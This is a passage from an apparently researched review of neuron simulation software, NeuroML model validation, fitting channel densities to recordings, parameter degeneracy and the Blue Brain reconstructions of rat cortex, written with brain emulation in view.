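NEURON began in the mid-1980s in John Moore's laboratory at Duke University as a tool for studying spikes in squid axons, according to *Modernizing the NEURON Simulator for Sustainability, Portability, and Performance* (Awile, Kumbhar and colleagues, 2022). Users write channel and synapse equations in a language called NMODL and assemble cells and networks with scripts in Python or in NEURON's older language, hoc. They can change anything about the model in the middle of a run, which makes NEURON flexible but slow. A newer engine, CoreNEURON, doesn't allow such changes, but it is faster, uses less memory and can run on graphics processors. Every proposed change to NEURON's code now triggers an automatic build and tests on Linux, Windows and macOS.

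To run a network on many processors, a NEURON user has to write extra code for the communication between them. NetPyNE, a Python package described by Dura-Bernal, Suter and colleagues (2019) in *NetPyNE, a tool for data-driven multiscale modeling of brain circuits*, handles this and leaves the simulation itself to NEURON. The modeller gives NetPyNE a declarative description, meaning a list of facts about the network instead of a program that builds it. The list can include how the chance of a connection depends on the two cells' depth in the cortex, and how synapses are spread along the dendrites. NetPyNE then creates the cells and connections, divides them among processors and collects the results. It also submits batches of runs with different parameter values, and can search for good values with an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps the best candidates from each batch and varies them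 to make the next. *Multiscale model of primary motor cortex circuits*, which models mouse cortex, used NetPyNE in this way.

Other tools do related jobs:

- Arbor simulates multi-compartment cells on large computers. It is faster than NEURON on such machines but supports fewer mechanisms, and integrate-and-fire is its only ready-made point neuron.
- EDEN loads NeuroML files directly and generates machine code suited to each model.
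- PyNN is a Python language for networks, mostly of point neurons. A user can move a network from one simulator to another, or onto brain-inspired hardware, by changing one line.
- SONATA is a data format that stores large networks compactly.

NeuroML can exchange models or parts of models with PyNN and SONATA. *The NeuroML ecosystem for standardized multi-scale modeling in neuroscience* (Sinha et al., 2025) describes which kinds of NeuroML model each program can run.

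| Program | Abstract point neurons | Single compartment | Multiple compartments | Ion-channel conductances | Parallel runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| jNeuroML / pyNeuroML | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| NEURON | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| NetPyNE | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EDEN | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MOOSE | Yes | Yes | Limited | Yes | No |
| PyNN | Yes | Yes | Limited | Limited | Yes |
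| NEST | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Brian2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Limited |
| Arbor | Limited | Yes | Yes | Limited | Yes |

The entries describe what the NeuroML tools can pass to each program, and a program may be able to do more on its own. NEURON, for instance, has run in parallel for years. Only NetPyNE and EDEN have full support in every column, and NetPyNE uses NEURON for the calculations.

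The reference simulators in the first row are the NeuroML project's own programs, and they cannot run multi-compartment cells. In the public reviews of the preprint, one reviewer found it strange to call such a program the "core" simulation engine. In *c302*, a NeuroML model of the worm's nervous system, jNeuroML can run only the versions with single-compartment neurons, and the rest need NEURON. A standard normally has a reference program that shows how a file should be interpreted, but NeuroML has none for multi-compartment cells, so in practice modellers compare other simulators with NEURON.

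### What each check can catch

*Verification and reproducible curation of the BioModels repository* distinguishes between reproducing a model, by running it again and finding that the results support the article's claims, and verifying it, by showing that independent simulators give the same results. A shared format helps with both, and NeuroML's tools check a model in several stages.

Before a run, NeuroML's validation tools compare the model file with the schema, which defines the elements a file may contain, where they may appear and what form their values take. A voltage of "0.5 s" fails because the schema requires a number followed by V or mV. The tools also check for contradictions within the model, such as a channel density that refers to an undefined channel, a synapse on a nonexistent segment, or a cell with two segments that lack a parent, which would make it two separate pieces.

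LEMS expresses every quantity in terms of the seven SI base dimensions, so it can flag dimensionally inconsistent equations, such as one that adds a current to a voltage. It also converts units automatically. If one laboratory gives a channel density in millisiemens per square centimetre and another in siemens per square metre, both files work without editing.

The OSB Model Validation framework (OMV) compares a model's output, such as spike times, with an expected value and reports any difference beyond a set tolerance. OSB stands for Open Source Brain, a website where modellers share, inspect and run standardised models. OMV repeats its tests as models and simulators change, and the 2019 Open Source Brain paper reports 351 tests over 23 simulator configurations in 27 projects. Despite its name, OMV is a software check. It shows that a model still behaves as expected after a conversion or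 an update, but the expected behaviour may have been wrong from the start.

Among these tools, only SciUnit and NeuronUnit compare models with biological measurements. SciUnit is a framework for testing models against data, and NeuronUnit extends it to neurons and ion channels. Birgiolas, Jarvis and colleagues (2019), in an abstract for the *28th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting*, describe an automated pipeline that runs simulated versions of the Allen Institute's experiments on real neurons, using NeuroML models instead. A good score counts as biological validation only if the modeller did not tune the cell to the same recordings, which the software cannot check.

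The earlier checks can miss a typing error in the file fragment. If someone enters a potassium density of 3.6 instead of 36, the file is still well formed, its units are correct, and every simulator will simulate the same wrong cell. The schema also accepts −77V typed for −77mV, a thousandfold error, because volts are an allowed unit. A single run would expose that mistake, but a channel density that is wrong by a factor of two is harder to notice because the cell may still fire plausibly.

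### How closely simulators agree

In 2010, Gleeson and colleagues converted a model of a hippocampal pyramidal cell into NeuroML and ran it on four simulators, NEURON, GENESIS, MOOSE and PSICS. They injected a brief current at the cell body and compared the voltage at five places in the cell. The traces were very similar, even though GENESIS and MOOSE used fewer compartments and PSICS simulated each channel at its own position.

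Longer runs were harder to match. The same group converted cells from a large model of cortex and thalamus with 22 kinds of conductance. With all 22 in a single compartment, NEURON, GENESIS and MOOSE produced indistinguishable spike times. In the full branching cells, some spike times differed, mainly because the simulators position the resistance between compartments differently. One scheme splits it evenly about the centre, as in the equation for joined compartments given earlier, and another places it all at one end. The simulators converged with shorter compartments, but GENESIS generally needed shorter ones than the others. The disagreement therefore came from the cable calculation, which LEMS leaves to the simulator.

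They then built a network of 56 of these cells with about 8,100 connections. With fine compartments and a time step of 0.001 ms, 25 times shorter than usual, the three simulators gave similar spike times for the first 200 ms. After that, spike times differed between simulators, and some spikes appeared in one simulator but not in another. At more typical settings, the divergence started earlier and was much larger.

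Sandberg and Bostrom's softer definition of emulation allows this kind of divergence, but the divergence still limits what a modeller can claim. If a result depends on the exact time of one spike half a second into a run, it may come from the simulator rather than the model. Firing rates and correlations are safer if someone has checked that they hold up in a different simulator.

 
Panagiotou, Sidiropoulos and colleagues (2022), in *EDEN*, took 1,105 neuron models from a public database, injected the same steady current of 2 nanoamperes into each cell body for 80 ms, and compared the voltage traces from EDEN and NEURON. EDEN failed to run 7 of the models, and the NeuroML-to-NEURON converter failed on 24. For the rest:

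| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average voltage difference, as a share of the trace's full range | Typically about 5%; under 10% for 99% of models |
| Difference in average time between spikes | Within 5% for 90% of models; within 10% for 98% |

The differences in spike interval centred on +2.5 percent instead of zero, so they were partly systematic. The voltage measure exaggerates disagreement in fast-firing cells, because two identical spikes that are slightly out of step count as a large error. The test used only one kind of input at the cell body and no synapses, so it is weak evidence of how well the programs agree on signals arriving along the dendrites.

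In the same paper, NEURON and EDEN agreed on a wrong result. One of the benchmark networks was a model of the cerebellum's granule cell layer, extended to have several compartments per cell. Its granule cells never fired in either simulator because their inhibitory synapses were too strong. The file was valid, but the network was useless as a model of the tissue, so Panagiotou and colleagues went back to the original single-compartment version to analyze network activity.

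### Why emulation would need a common format

Emulating even a mouse brain would require models of a great many types of neuron, channel and synapse, and no single laboratory can measure and fit them all. A shared format lets laboratories pool their models. The Open Source Brain project tested this with a question about cortex. In some networks, excitatory cells drive each other so strongly that only inhibition prevents runaway activity. Theory predicts that if the inhibitory cells in such a network receive less excitation from outside, they will, paradoxically, fire more, because the excitatory cells are less inhibited, become more active and drive them harder.

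Simple models had shown this effect, and the project tested whether it would persist in models with more biological detail. Its modellers took the wiring from one published model, the membrane conductances from another, recordings from the Allen Institute, and a branching pyramidal cell from a fourth source. They built three networks, the most detailed of which had 10 branching cells among simpler ones, and the effect appeared in all three. The format made the parts compatible as software, but the modellers still had to rescale the borrowed conductances until the cells fired like the recorded ones.

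A common format also makes models easier to inspect. Open Source Brain can show a cell's channel densities or a network's connections in a web browser, so a physiologist who doesn't program can check them without reading the original Fortran or simulator scripts. The claim that a model is an emulation rests on its internal causes, so outsiders need to be able to examine them.

*NeuroML-DB* (Birgiolas, Haynes and colleagues, 2023) describes a database that runs standard simulated experiments on every cell it holds, so that users can compare cells from different laboratories under the same conditions. ModelDB, an older archive, keeps models in their original languages with enough code to reproduce at least one figure from the article. According to *EBRAINS Live Papers*, ModelDB generally doesn't record the data that modellers used to tune and validate their models, and Open Source Brain doesn't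 prioritize such data. Without this information, an outsider who tests a model against a recording cannot easily tell whether the test is independent of the data used to tune the model.

### Uptake, size and missing mechanisms

In 2023 NeuroML-DB held 1,584 models from 45 publications. The Blue Brain Project's 2015 model of rat cortex supplied 1,035 of them, and the top three sources supplied 82 percent. Most were cells or parts of cells, and only 11 were networks. Thousands of neuron models exist, but most modellers write them in the language of one simulator, and conversion comes later, if at all. The large comparison of EDEN with NEURON drew on this database, so its 1,105 models represent fewer than 1,105 independent ways of building a neuron.

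XML files become very large for big networks. Each connection takes roughly 100 characters of text, so the fly's 50 million synapses would fill about 5 gigabytes, and a mouse's more than 200 billion would fill over 20 terabytes. NeuroML can also store networks in a compact binary form and export them to SONATA, which keeps files manageable for networks the size of a cortex. NeuroMLlite, a prototype package, stores the rule that generates a network, so that modellers can produce many variants from it.

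A new synapse model is easy to add to NeuroML if it takes in a voltage and gives out a current, as existing ones do, but the schema cannot check it until the NeuroML board adds it to the standard. Dendrites that grow or lose branches during learning do not fit the format, and supporting them would require a change to the structure of the language, approved by its scientific committee. Work is under way to improve support for chemical signalling inside cells by linking NeuroML to SBML, the standard format in systems biology. For now, a modeller who wants neuromodulators to act through their chemical pathways, or a brain that rewires itself, will mostly have to write code for one simulator again.

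## Fitting models to single neurons, and how many different fits work

A valid model file can still contain the wrong channel densities, because nobody has measured most of them in the modelled cell. Modellers usually estimate these densities by adjusting them until the simulated cell responds to injected current as recorded cells do.

### From a recording to an error score

The recordings come from patch clamp. An experimenter presses a fine glass pipette against a neuron, usually in a slice of living brain tissue, and breaks through the membrane so that the fluid in the pipette joins the fluid in the cell. The pipette can then inject current and measure the voltage. Common stimuli are steps of constant current, slow ramps, and noise that resembles the input a cell gets in a living brain.

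Comparing the recorded and simulated voltages point by point works badly. Spikes are so brief that a model whose spikes all arrive 3 ms late can score worse than a model that never fires. Most modellers therefore reduce each recording to features, such as the firing rate, the height and width of the spikes and the delay before the first one. The error in a feature is then

error = |model value − mean recorded value| / standard deviation of the recorded values

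When a model's error is measured in standard deviations of the recorded cells, the model has to be most precise on the features that vary least between cells. In the rat cells that Hay, Hill and colleagues (2011) used in *Models of Neocortical Layer 5b Pyramidal Cells*, the firing rate at a medium current averaged 14.5 Hz, with a standard deviation of 0.56 Hz, so a model that fires at 13.4 Hz is off by 2 standard deviations. The gap between the first two spikes at a low current averaged 58 ms, with a standard deviation of 33 ms, so a model with a gap of 20 ms is off by only 1.1 standard deviations.

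Trying every combination of parameter values is impossible, since 22 parameters with ten values each would give 10²² models. Most groups instead use an evolutionary search, like the one in NetPyNE. It starts from perhaps a thousand random parameter sets and runs for hundreds of batches, called generations. BluePyOpt, an open-source Python package from the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, runs such searches with NEURON. A search may miss the best solution, so modellers repeat it from several random starting points.

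### The layer 5 pyramidal cell

Hay and colleagues modelled a large pyramidal cell in layer 5 of rat cortex, whose main dendrite reaches up to the surface of the brain. The cell produces ordinary sodium spikes near its cell body, and can produce a calcium spike, which lasts nearly 40 ms, far up the main dendrite. A brief current at the cell body causes one sodium spike, which also travels back up the dendrite. If synaptic input reaches the top of the dendrite within a few milliseconds of that spike, together they trigger a calcium spike, and the cell fires two more sodium spikes. This lets the cell detect when inputs to its top and bottom coincide.

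Hay and colleagues fitted their model to 20 features, ten for firing under steady current and ten for this dendritic behaviour. The steady-current features came from 11 cells, and the dendritic ones from five others and from published measurements. The model had 22 free parameters, mostly channel densities, on a traced cell of about 200 compartments. They accepted a model if every feature was within 2 to 3 standard deviations of the experimental mean.

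Fitting only the dendritic features gave 899 acceptable models, but an example fired too slowly under steady current. Fitting only the steady-current features gave 52, and an example of those could not produce a calcium spike. A search on all 20 features at once, with 5,000 models over 2,000 generations, failed. The only approach that worked was to fit the dendrite first, fix its parameters, and then fit the cell body to both sets of features, which gave four acceptable models.

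Even the best of the four involved a trade-off. Its firing rate levelled off too early as the current rose, because calcium took 460 ms to clear from beneath the membrane. Shortening this to 300 ms corrected the firing rate, but the calcium spike then triggered one extra sodium spike instead of two. Hay and colleagues suspect that their simple calcium equation is the cause, in which case no choice of densities would satisfy both requirements. Spikes in the main model also start in the cell body, whereas in real cells they start in the axon. A version with spikes starting in the axon matched the firing, but its spikes faded too much on the way up the dendrite.

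Hay and colleagues then tested the best model on a stimulus they had not used in the fitting, a train of five brief pulses at the cell body. In real cells, such a train triggers a calcium spike once its frequency passes a critical value, which averages about 100 Hz but ranges from 50 to 200 Hz across cells. The model's critical frequency was also about 100 Hz, which is a modest success because real cells vary so widely.

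The densities transferred less well to other cells' shapes. On a second, similar cell, they gave good firing under steady current, but the dendrite was too excitable and a single pulse at the cell body set off the whole burst. When Hay and colleagues refitted this cell, it needed between 84 and 95.5 picosiemens of sodium conductance per square micrometre of upper dendrite, below the first cell's range of 101 to 133.5. A third cell, whose main dendrite forked only 200 µm from the cell body instead of 650 µm, fired wrongly even under steady current. Refitting corrected that, but they found no good solution for its calcium spikes.

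### Fitting cells by the hundred

Large projects automate this procedure. At the Allen Institute, Gouwens, Berg and colleagues modelled 170 individual cells from the visual cortex of adult mice, each with its own shape and recordings (*Systematic generation of biophysically detailed models for diverse cortical neuron types*, 2018). The Blue Brain Project instead modelled typical cells. Reva, Rössert and colleagues sorted recordings from young rats into 11 firing types, averaged the features within each type, and fitted 40 models to the averages (*A universal workflow for creation, validation, and generalization of detailed neuronal models*, 2023).

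| | Hay and colleagues | Gouwens and colleagues | Reva and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | Rat, 36 days old | Adult mouse | Rat, 14 to 16 days old |
| Source of the target features | Averages over several cells | The modelled cell itself | Averages over cells of one firing type |
| Free parameters | 22 | 15 or 16 | 31 for the layer 5 pyramidal cell |
| Voltage-gated channels | Cell body and dendrites | Cell body only | Cell body, dendrites and axon |
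| Outcome | 4 models fit all features | 170 models, median error 0.59 standard deviations | 40 models, which worked on 64% of the other shapes tried |

The Allen models were fitted to 12 features from a single current step. Gouwens and colleagues left out cells whose average error exceeded 3 standard deviations and a few with distorted spikes. They don't report how many cells they left out, so the success rate is unknown. Their median error also isn't directly comparable with Hay and colleagues' errors, because the two groups defined the standard deviation differently. Gouwens and colleagues used the variation between repeated trials on the same cell for about a third of the cells and a preset tolerance for the rest, while Hay and colleagues used the variation between cells.

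Many of the first Allen models matched the training current step but stopped firing at higher currents. Their voltage stayed high after a spike and their sodium channels never recovered, which did not happen in the real cells. Gouwens and colleagues fixed this by simulating one strong step during the search and penalising any model that stopped firing. For fast-firing inhibitory cells, the channel equations borrowed from the layer 5 model often could not produce narrow enough spikes at any channel density, so the modellers had to replace several channel types.

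They tested the finished models on the noise, ramps and current steps from the original experiments. Models with smaller training errors tended to predict the spike times under noise better, but there were clear exceptions in both directions. On ramps, the models' first spike came at about the right time on average, but the error varied widely from cell to cell. In most models, the firing rate rose with current much as it did in the cell, but in models of fast-firing cells it rose too slowly. All these stimuli went into the cell body, and the dendrites had no voltage-gated channels, so the tests show little about how the models would combine synaptic inputs. Later models of Allen cells have active dendrites, and those in *Structure and function of axo-axonic inhibition* have 43 free parameters each.

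Reva and colleagues tested their model of a layer 5 pyramidal cell on three kinds of stimulus that they had not used to fit it. Most features were less than 5 standard deviations off, but on the ramp the number of spikes and the time of the first spike were off by 8 standard deviations. The model's dendrites were more accurate. When the main dendrite had a realistic thickness for an adult rat, spikes travelling back up it faded with a length constant of 651 µm, compared with 676 µm in experiments.

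They then tried their fitted densities on other cell shapes. Starting from 1,015 traced cells, they made 141,733 variants by rescaling and recombining branches. Pairing these with suitable models gave 366,926 combinations, of which 233,941 passed a lenient test. Each feature could be off by up to 5 standard deviations or five times the original cell's error, whichever was larger. The pass rate was 73 percent for pyramidal cells but only 6 to 13 percent for three inhibitory types with irregular or delayed firing. The pyramidal cells that failed mostly had too little membrane at the start of the axon for the size of their dendrites. The fitted axonal sodium density was barely high enough for the original cell to fire, so a cell with a slightly smaller axon did not fire.

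Nearly all of the 4.2 million neurons in the rat cortex model by Isbister and colleagues use ion channel densities fitted to another cell of the same type. A second filter discards any neuron whose average error is above 2 standard deviations.

### Twenty million versions of a small circuit

Even when a search finds parameters that fit, a quite different set might fit equally well. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) examined this for a small circuit in the lobster's stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of neurons that controls its stomach. The circuit produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three kinds of neuron fire bursts in a fixed order about every 1.5 seconds. They reduced the circuit to three model neurons, each with eight membrane conductances and no branches, joined by seven inhibitory synapses.

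Prinz and colleagues chose five versions of the first neuron, five of the second and six of the third, which gives 150 combinations. Four of the synapses could have any of five strengths, from 0 to 100 nanosiemens, and the other three any of six. That gives 5⁴ × 6³ = 135,000 sets of synapses and 20,250,000 circuits. They simulated every circuit, which took several months.

To decide which circuits were realistic, they measured 15 properties of the rhythm in 99 lobsters, including its period and the length of each burst. About 4 million of the circuits, or 20 percent, fired in the right order. Of these, 452,516, or 2.2 percent of all the circuits, also had all 15 properties within 2 standard deviations of the lobsters' average. All 150 combinations of neurons appeared among the successful circuits, and six of the seven synapses took every strength from absent to extremely strong. The seventh,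 from the second neuron to the third, almost always had to be weak.

Most synapses still varied over the full range when Prinz and colleagues required a stricter match. They picked one fast, one medium and one slow circuit and found 534, 633 and 207 others, respectively, that came within 10 percent of them on all 15 properties. In one pair of circuits with nearly identical rhythms, the membrane and synaptic conductances they compared all differed at least threefold.

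Very different parameter values can produce nearly the same activity, which is called degeneracy. The parameters still matter, since almost 98 percent of the circuits failed. Their values have to suit each other, but many combinations do. The finding also holds for much simpler models. In *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, a computer evolved simple circuits to match the timing of the pyloric rhythm, and seven of their 15 parameters ranged over more than 94 percent of the allowed values.

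The database can show which circuits would work but not which of them evolution and development produce, so it can't settle whether real lobsters vary this much. *Models wagging the dog*, by Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues, critically examined the claim that they do, using the group's own experiments and models. Prinz and colleagues do cite measurements in which the conductances of one identified neuron differed severalfold between animals. They also note that real circuits must keep working under many neuromodulators, which might rule out some of their 452,516 matching circuits. The dispute matters less for emulation than it may seem, because even if all lobsters were nearly identical, a modeller who had only recordings of the rhythm could not tell which of the matching circuits was the lobster's.

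### Why a good match does not identify the mechanism

Suppose a cell's spikes end at the right time whenever its potassium conductance reaches 40 units, and two channel types with the same timing supply that conductance. One model has 30 units of type A and 10 of type B, and another has 10 of A and 30 of B. The two models produce identical voltages, so they fit a recording of the untreated cell equally well. If an experimenter blocks type A with a drug, the first model keeps 10 units and the second keeps 30, and they behave very differently.

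Different parameter sets can also fit a detailed neuron model about equally well. Reva and colleagues reran their search for the layer 5 cell from a different random start and got a second model with a similar score. During firing, the second model relied more on a low-voltage calcium channel and less on sodium, and it had a different mix of potassium currents. The researchers had also changed the first model's parameters one at a time and found that 26 of the 31 clearly affected the features. These results are compatible because changing parameters one at a time can't reveal trade-offs between them. In the potassium example, changing either channel type alone alters the voltage, but raising one and lowering the other by the same amount does not.

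The Allen models give some idea of how much information the fit loses. Gouwens and colleagues trained a classifier to sort cells into three inhibitory classes and one pyramidal class. It classified 79 percent of cells correctly from the recorded features, 81 percent from the models' features, and only 64 percent from the fitted densities. With ten finer types, the figures were 53, 52 and 24 percent. The models preserved the differences in firing between types, but their densities reflected those differences poorly. Adding a few measures of the cell's shape to the densities raised the 24 percent to 44 percent, partly because the same densities cause different firing in cells of different shapes.

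A fitted cell that fires correctly therefore counts only as a simulation, in the roadmap's narrow sense, until someone shows that its currents are also right. Testing this in a single cell means blocking a channel, cooling the tissue or silencing an input, and comparing the response with the model's prediction. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* applies the idea within models, by changing the conductances in 100 different versions of the lobster circuit with similar outputs. The rhythm tolerates changes to synapses better than changes to the neurons' own channels. At least in this circuit, modellers thus have more reason to worry about wrong channel densities than about wrong synaptic strengths.

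### The case against fitted cells, and the replies

Critics argue that detailed cell models do well at the task they were built for and poorly at others. Three public models of the layer 5 pyramidal cell did badly on simple computational tests outside their original purpose. The results above partly support this criticism. Models fitted to the dendrite failed at the cell body and vice versa, Allen models stopped firing at currents slightly beyond the training step, and densities fitted to one cell often failed on another.

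Real neurons vary too. Two living cells of the same type with different shapes probably also have different channel densities. That would explain why a fixed set of densities fails to transfer from one cell to the other, but not why a model fails on a new stimulus to the cell it was fitted to.

A second response is to build populations of models instead of one best model. Arnaudon, Reva and colleagues (2023), in *Controlling morpho-electrophysiological variability of neurons with detailed biophysical models*, use a Markov chain Monte Carlo method, which takes a random walk through the parameter space, samples mostly where errors are low, and keeps the acceptable models. They found that using the same densities for many cell shapes produces too little variety in firing, so the densities must vary too. *Higher-order interactions in neuronal function* uses the same kind of search on mouse cortical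 cells and reports 110,128 acceptable models of the layer 5 pyramidal cell, and 63,408 and 86,361 of two inhibitory types. The thresholds for acceptance were 3 or 5 standard deviations. A population shows what the data leave undecided, and a prediction that holds across all its members is safer than one from a single fit.

Simulation-based inference has the same aim but uses more explicit statistics. The modeller sets a plausible range for each parameter, draws many thousands of parameter sets at random, simulates them all, and trains a neural network on the parameters and results. Given a real recording, the trained network returns a probability for every parameter set. In the potassium example, the probabilities would form a ridge along all the pairs that add up to 40, showing that the recording fixes only the sum. These probabilities are only as good as the model. If the real cell has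 a channel that the equations lack, the network will still return a confident-looking distribution over the wrong parameters.

Gradient methods reduce the computation needed to fit a model. An evolutionary search shows how good each candidate is, but not which way to change it. Testing the direction by changing 22 parameters slightly, one at a time, takes 23 runs for every improvement. A differentiable simulator instead applies the chain rule to each step of its calculation. This gives the effect of every parameter on the error in roughly the computing time of a few runs, however many parameters there are. Jaxley, published in 2025, does this for branching neurons on graphics processors. Its developers used it to train a network of detailed neurons with 100,000 parameters, far too many for an evolutionary search. However, the error jumps whenever a small change adds or removes a spike, and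 in long runs the gradients can grow or shrink until they are useless.

Faster fitting makes it practical to fit many kinds of data together, which can rule out some solutions. It does not remove degeneracy, because gradient descent finds one solution without revealing the others. Zanichelli and colleagues count differentiable simulation among the field's advances since 2008, but warn that recordings of undisturbed activity often cannot determine a model's parameters.

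Gene activity could also constrain a model, because each channel type has its own genes and their activity gives some indication of which channels a cell makes. *Combined statistical-biophysical modeling links ion channel genes to physiology* (Bernaerts, Deistler and colleagues, 2025) studies this connection in cortical cell types. But Reva and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows how closely gene activity tracks the amount of channel protein in the membrane.

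### A typical cell or a particular one

For some purposes a typical cell is enough. A researcher who wants to know how layer 5 cells in general respond to coincident input can use any of the fitted models, or better a population of them, and look for results they share. Degeneracy helps here, because the modeller does not have to find the one true set of densities. The same is true for emulating a generic member of a species. Averaging the densities of models that work can still produce a model that doesn't. If two conductances work whenever their product is 9, then 1 and 9 work, as do 9 and 1, but the averages, 5 and 5, do not. Reva and colleagues avoid this by averaging features instead of densities, but they acknowledge that a single typical model discards the variation between cells, which a circuit may need.

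An emulation of a particular individual has to model each cell accurately enough that the errors don't add up. The Allen approach is the closest existing precedent, and it needs a lot of computation, but not an absurd amount. Each cell needed two fitting stages of 1 to 4 hours on 240 processor cores, or 480 to 1,920 core-hours in total. At that rate, fitting the mouse's 70 million neurons would take a million cores 4 to 15 years. Gradient methods might reduce this a great deal.

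The recordings are the harder part. Every neuron would have to be patched, and in several places to capture dendritic behaviour, which is not feasible for 70 million cells in one animal. The Blue Brain Project could not get all the recordings it needed from the same cell, so it combined dendritic recordings from some cells with cell-body recordings from others. An emulation made from a scan would therefore have to infer each cell's densities from its shape, type and molecular markers, and today's scans mostly do not show those markers.

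The way living neurons regulate themselves may offer a shortcut for fitting models. Prinz and colleagues discuss evidence that neurons adjust their own conductances to keep their activity near a target, and suggest that whole circuits may do so too. If modellers knew the rules for this adjustment, they could give each simulated cell a rough starting point and let it tune itself. This could produce a simulated brain whose cells all work, but each cell might settle on different conductances from its original, and the copy could then respond differently to a drug, a fever or a lost input.

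## The Blue Brain reconstructions of rat cortex

The Blue Brain Project combined fitted cell models into models of pieces of cortex. The neuroscientist Henry Markram founded it in 2005 at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, with the long-term aim of simulating an entire mammalian brain in detail. Two of its models cover rat somatosensory cortex, the part of the brain's surface that processes touch. The first, from 2015, represents about 0.3 cubic millimetres of tissue. The second represents eight neighbouring subregions and is about 140 times larger.

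An algorithm built both models by combining sparse measurements from many animals with general rules. The project called them reconstructions, which can mislead because neither came from a scan of a particular brain. Any emulation without a complete scan will need similar rules to fill gaps in the data.

### From cell counts to synapses

Markram, Muller and colleagues (2015), in *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry*, modelled the hind-limb area of two-week-old rats. They first estimated the density of neurons. Published values ranged from 40,000 to 80,000 per cubic millimetre, too low to account for the number of synapses, so they counted stained neurons in new tissue and got about 108,700. To set the block's width, they packed model neurons into wider and wider cylinders until the density of dendrites at the centre stopped rising, at a radius of 210 µm. With a cortex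 2.08 mm thick, that gave a block of 0.29 cubic millimetres containing about 31,000 neurons, 87 percent of them excitatory.

The team then chose a shape for each model neuron. The laboratory had filled more than 14,000 neurons with dye over the years, and 2,052 had stained well enough for experts to sort them into 55 types. The team traced 1,009 of these neurons in three dimensions. Slicing a brain cuts off some branches, so an algorithm regrew the missing ends. It then enlarged the pool by making copies with slightly different branch angles and lengths. Each position in the block received a cell of the right type whose branches would reach the right layers.

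Cells of the same shape can fire differently. The team sorted recordings into 11 firing types, which gave 207 combinations of shape and firing type. They used evolutionary search to fit ion channel densities in sample cells, copied the densities to other cells of the same kind, and kept the roughly 40 percent of models that passed tests with a separate set of stimuli.

Nobody had measured which of these neurons connect to which, so the algorithm inferred the wiring from their shapes. It first listed every place where an axon passed close enough to another cell to form a synapse, about 638 million candidate contacts in all. Most of these can't be synapses. If they were, some types of cell would connect to nearly all of their neighbours, and many pairs would share far too many contacts. The algorithm removed the excess in three passes:

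1. It deleted a random fraction of all contacts, which thinned out the pairs that shared too many.
2. It deleted every connection made of only a few contacts, because connected pairs in real tissue usually share several synapses.
3. It deleted more whole connections at random until the spacing of synapses along each axon matched the measured spacing.

About 36.7 million synapses remained after pruning, one in 17 of the candidates. They form some 8 million connections, with an average of 3.6 synapses in an excitatory connection and 13.9 in an inhibitory one. The pruning targets the number of synapses per connection and the density of synapses along the axons, so agreement with experiments on those shows only that the algorithm worked as intended. How often two types of cell connect is a result of the procedure rather than a target, so comparing it with experiments tests the reconstruction.

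The team then had to assign strengths and short-term behaviour to the synapses. The block contains 1,941 possible pairings of cell types, and experimenters had studied only a few of them. The team filled in the rest with rules, one of which makes every synapse between pyramidal cells weaken with repeated use. For strength, they started from nine pairings with measured conductances and found that the simulated responses were too small. They concluded that the measurements were too low, because an electrode at the cell body controls the voltage poorly at a distant synapse, and raised the conductances about threefold for excitatory connections and twofold for inhibitory ones. The nine pairings then matched the measured responses by construction. Ten other pairings, which took their strengths from the averages of broad classes, gave a modest correlation of 0.6 with the measured responses. Most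 of the 1,941 pairings have no measurement to compare with.

The last step concerns axons that enter from outside the block. From the length of dendrite available, Markram and colleagues estimated that the tissue holds about 184 million synapses, and a separate electron microscope count gave 182 million. Neurons in the block form only a fifth of these. The rest belong to axons from elsewhere in the brain, and without their input the block hardly fires. In the 2015 model, the team compensated crudely by injecting a steady current into every cell body.

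### What the 2015 model reproduced

The main finding was that the simulated network's activity depended on the concentration of calcium in the fluid around the cells. Calcium affects how reliably synapses release neurotransmitter, and its effect differs between excitatory and inhibitory synapses. Brain slices in a dish usually sit in fluid with 2 millimoles per litre, about twice the level in a living brain. At that concentration, a simulated slice of about 140,000 neurons produced slow bursts in which all layers fired together about once a second. At 1 millimole per litre, the bursts disappeared and the neurons fired irregularly. Lowering calcium from 2 to 1.3 millimoles per litre shifted the balance between excitation and inhibition by a factor of about 3.5 in favour of inhibition. The team then recorded from real slices at high and low calcium and saw the same change. This is the strongest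 result in the paper because the prediction came before the experiment.

The switch between the two states was sharp. In five versions of the block, each with layer thicknesses and cell densities from a different animal, it happened between 1.23 and 1.31 millimoles. Versions built from averaged data differed less from one another than these five did.

Markram and colleagues also compared the model with recordings from living animals without changing its parameters to fit each experiment, a strategy they called "zero tweak". In a simulated whisker flick, most responses came within 10 to 20 milliseconds and inhibitory cells generally fired first, as in anaesthetised rats, but fewer cells reduced their firing than in the animals. Groups of three model cells repeated precisely timed sequences of spikes. Some cells fired in step with the rest of the population and others fired independently, but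 the share that fired in step was somewhat higher than in the recordings.

But the match depended on the calcium level. All these comparisons used about 1.25 millimoles, near the switch. The paper gives a range of 0.9 to 1.1 millimoles in living brains, rising to 1.2 or 1.3 during the passage from waking to sleep. When the team lowered the model to 1.0 millimole, the repeating three-cell sequences vanished. So although the parameters stayed fixed, the researchers had chosen a calcium level at which the phenomena appear, and it was above the usual waking range. The model also failed to alternate between long active and silent periods as sleeping cortex does. Markram and colleagues suggest that this may need the thalamus, which relays sensory signals to the cortex, or neuromodulators, which the model lacks. It also lacks gap junctions, glia and long-term plasticity.

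### Eight subregions

Two papers in *eLife* describe the second model. Reimann, Bolaños-Puchet and colleagues (2024) describe its structure in *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part I, anatomy)*, and Isbister and colleagues describe its physiology and the simulations. The model covers the somatosensory cortex of a young rat except for the barrel field, the area devoted to the whiskers. It contains 4.2 million neurons of 60 shape types, all derived from 1,017 traced cells.

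The two papers on the model give different synapse counts because only Reimann and colleagues include synapses from the thalamus, which is outside the modelled cortex. They count 14.2 billion synapses, while Isbister and colleagues count 13.2 billion, of which 9.1 billion are between nearby cells and 4.1 billion link cells further apart.

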